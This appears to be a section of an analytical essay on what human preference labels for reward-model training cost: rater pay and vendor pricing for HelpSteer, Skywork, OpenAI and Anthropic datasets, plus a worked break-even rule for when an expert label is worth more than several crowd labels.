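For HelpSteer3-Preference, NVIDIA asked raters to do much more than choose between two responses. Under the guidelines that Wang and colleagues published, each rater also scored both responses on five attributes, justified each helpfulness score in 50 to 250 words, and explained the final preference in 10 to 50 words. If three raters per pair wrote only the minimum, they produced more than 13 million words. The reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss used only the preferences. Reading also took longer than for HelpSteer2-Preference, because the average conversation leading up to the two responses had 2,638 characters, up from 711.

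HelpSteer3's raters judged an average of only 19 to 32 of the released pairs each, while Skywork's annotators each judged several thousand. Recruiting, testing and training a person costs about the same either way, so it adds far more to the cost of each label when that person labels only a few pairs.

OpenAI's 2020 training set took "thousands of labeler hours" and significant researcher time, according to Stiennon and colleagues. If that means between 2,000 and 10,000 hours, each comparison took two to nine minutes, including the notes that contractors wrote before reading the post. OpenAI couldn't afford to have contractors also spend a similar amount of time writing summaries, so it never tested whether imitating those summaries would work as well as learning from preferences.

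With one rating per response, HelpSteer2's 73,000 ratings could also have covered about 36,000 pairs instead of 10,681. By the earlier calculation, spreading labels this way yields more information when errors are random and new responses are cheap to generate. NVIDIA's papers don't compare the two designs.

### Pay and price

A rater's pay is only part of what a developer spends on a label. When a developer hires a vendor such as Scale AI, the vendor's price also has to cover recruitment, screening, training, review, rejected work and profit. Published figures are mostly for pay, and usually the pay of general raters.

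*AlpacaFarm* (2023), a project that simulates human feedback, paid crowd workers $0.25 per pair of responses and aimed for $15 an hour, which allows one minute per pair. Each candidate received $6.50 for a qualification round of 24 pairs. If half the candidates fail and each successful one then labels 100 pairs, qualification raises the cost from $0.25 to $0.38 per pair.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports a pay rate of $15 an hour. Participants who were first taught a particular way of forming preferences took about twice as long as those who were not. Participants received $7.50 in the study that included this teaching and $3.75 in a later one without it. Teaching labelers can therefore raise the cost of labels considerably, even at the same hourly rate.

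How workers are paid can affect quality as well as cost. Anthropic tried to pay all its workers well above California's minimum wage, but it paid those on Mechanical Turk by the task, which Bai and colleagues acknowledge encouraged quicker conversations. About half of the roughly 30 regular workers came from Upwork, but those from Mechanical Turk usually supplied 80% to 85% of the group's weekly comparisons. OpenAI avoided this incentive to work quickly by paying its contractors by the hour.

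Reliable figures for specialists are much harder to find. NVIDIA's papers on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3-Preference give neither the raters' wages nor the vendors' prices. They state that Scale AI sets pay according to the project, the skills required and the local cost of living. The vendor for the Multilingual part, Translated, pays at least the local minimum wage.

Specialists may not always earn more than general raters. About 57% of HelpSteer3's General raters lived in the United States. Of its programmers, 25% lived in the United States, 20% in India and 15% in Egypt. Because pay depends partly on local living costs, some programmers may have earned less per hour than general raters in the United States.

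Wang and colleagues also note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists in 2025, even though they had the strongest language models. This suggests that the companies consider specialists worth the price for some tasks. The hiring is weak evidence about preference labels, because the specialists may have been hired to write difficult questions and example answers instead.

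Liu and colleagues at Skywork give the most detailed costs, estimating that each labeled pair cost $0.10 to $0.70 and took 10 seconds to 5 minutes. At 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for nine months, the total would be between $8,000 and $82,000. Another team would probably pay more, since some of the labelers were authors who received no extra pay. If the slowest pairs were also the most expensive, $0.70 for five minutes is only $8.40 an hour.

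Liu and colleagues also suggest how to spend $50,000. They assume $0.50 for a human label, $0.05 for a label from language models guided by human examples, and $0.01 for each pair filtered automatically. One option is to spend the whole budget on 100,000 human labels. The other is to buy 50,000 human labels and 500,000 guided model labels, then filter several million more pairs. But the labels in the second option already cost $50,000, which leaves nothing for the filtering. The team also didn't test whether 50,000 human labels would be enough.

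Discarded and repeated labels can make a released pair cost far more than a single judgment. If each of HelpSteer2's 128,000 ratings took five minutes and raters earned $15 an hour, their pay would come to $160,000, or about $15 per released pair, before reviews or vendor fees. NVIDIA has published neither the time nor the wage, so these figures are only illustrative, but at those rates a set of 10,681 pairs could cost more to produce than 100,000 of Skywork's labels.

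### When an expert label is worth its price

The exchange rate between noisy and accurate labels, which earlier made one expert label worth about 1.8 crowd labels, gives a general break-even rule for hiring experts. If experts choose the better response with probability p_e and crowd annotators with probability p_c, an expert label is worth its price when

((2p_e − 1) / (2p_c − 1))² > (price of an expert label) / (price of a crowd label)

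If experts are right 90% of the time and crowd annotators 70%, the left side is (0.8/0.4)², so an expert label is worth up to 4 times the price of a crowd label. With accuracies of 80% and 55%, the limit rises to 36 times. The gap in accuracy is only slightly wider, but labels quickly lose value as accuracy nears 50%.

| Crowd accuracy | Highest price ratio, experts 80% accurate | Highest price ratio, experts 90% accurate |
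|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 1.8 |
| 70% | 2.3 | 4 |
| 60% | 9 | 16 |
| 55% | 36 | 64 |

The rule uses prices per label, not per hour. An expert who charges four times as much per hour as a crowd annotator and takes twice as long costs eight times as much per label. At that price, an expert who is right 90% of the time is worth hiring only if crowd annotators are right less than about 64% of the time.

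Experts may also be less accurate than a developer expects. In JudgmentBench, practicing attorneys chose the response meant to be better 66.9% of the time. If that figure is their true accuracy and crowd annotators would be right 60% of the time, an attorney's label is worth only 2.9 crowd labels. The 60% is a guess, because nobody collected crowd labels for those tasks.

Small errors in measuring the crowd's accuracy can greatly change the estimate of how many crowd labels equal one expert label. Suppose a developer tests crowd annotators on 100 pairs with known answers and they get 55 right. The margin of error is about 10 percentage points. If their true accuracy is 65%, one label from an expert who is right 80% of the time is worth 4 crowd labels, but if it is 50%, no number of crowd labels would be enough. Even if the crowd scored 55% on 2,500 test pairs, the expert label could be worth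 anywhere between about 18 and 100 crowd labels.

Like the earlier exchange rate, the rule assumes that errors are independent and random, that each rater is equally accurate on every pair, and that accurate raters split almost evenly. If 90% of accurate raters would instead make the same choice, the ratio for accuracies of 90% and 70% rises from 4 to about 6. The rule also assumes that both groups are answering the same question.

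Another assumption is that new pairs are free and plentiful. If they cost money, the developer should add that cost to the price of both crowd and expert labels. Suppose a crowd label costs $0.50 and an expert label costs $5, ten times as much. If writing the prompt and generating the responses costs $2 per pair, a crowd-labeled pair costs $2.50 and an expert-labeled pair costs $7, only 2.8 times as much. Experts who are right 90% of the time would then be worth hiring instead of a crowd that is right 70% of the time.

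When pairs are scarce, crowd annotators have to label the same ones repeatedly, which is less efficient than labeling new ones. If an expert is right 90% of the time and each crowd annotator is right 70% of the time, matching one expert label takes a majority vote of nine crowd labels, compared with four if each label went to a different pair. With accuracies of 80% and 55%, it takes about 70 instead of 36.

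Experts are more valuable than the rule implies when crowd annotators make the same errors. Suppose the worse answer sounds more confident in a fifth of pairs, and crowd annotators always get those pairs wrong but get 87.5% of the others right. Their overall accuracy is 70%, so a label from an expert who is right 90% of the time appears to be worth 4 crowd labels. But the expert's label is worth only 1.1 crowd labels on the ordinary pairs, and no number of crowd labels can replace it on the pairs the crowd always gets wrong. A developer who could identify those pairs in advance would hire experts only for them.

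Skywork's results suggest that this problem also affects labels from language models. On objective questions, language models alone agreed with the gold labels 75% of the time, and annotators working with them agreed 87% of the time. If these rates equal accuracy, one label from the annotators is worth 2.2 model labels. It costs ten times as much in Liu and colleagues' budget, so by the rule a developer should buy the model labels.

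In their experiment, however, human filtering of new pairs raised the reward model's score 2.3 points above the seed model's, while filtering by language models alone raised it only 0.1. The budgets were not equal, because the language models did not get ten times as many pairs to filter, but errors the models share could explain the gap.

Experts can share errors and tastes too, and when they do, the rule may overstate their value. For example, it would overstate the value of the creative-writing experts if the goal were to please the general public.
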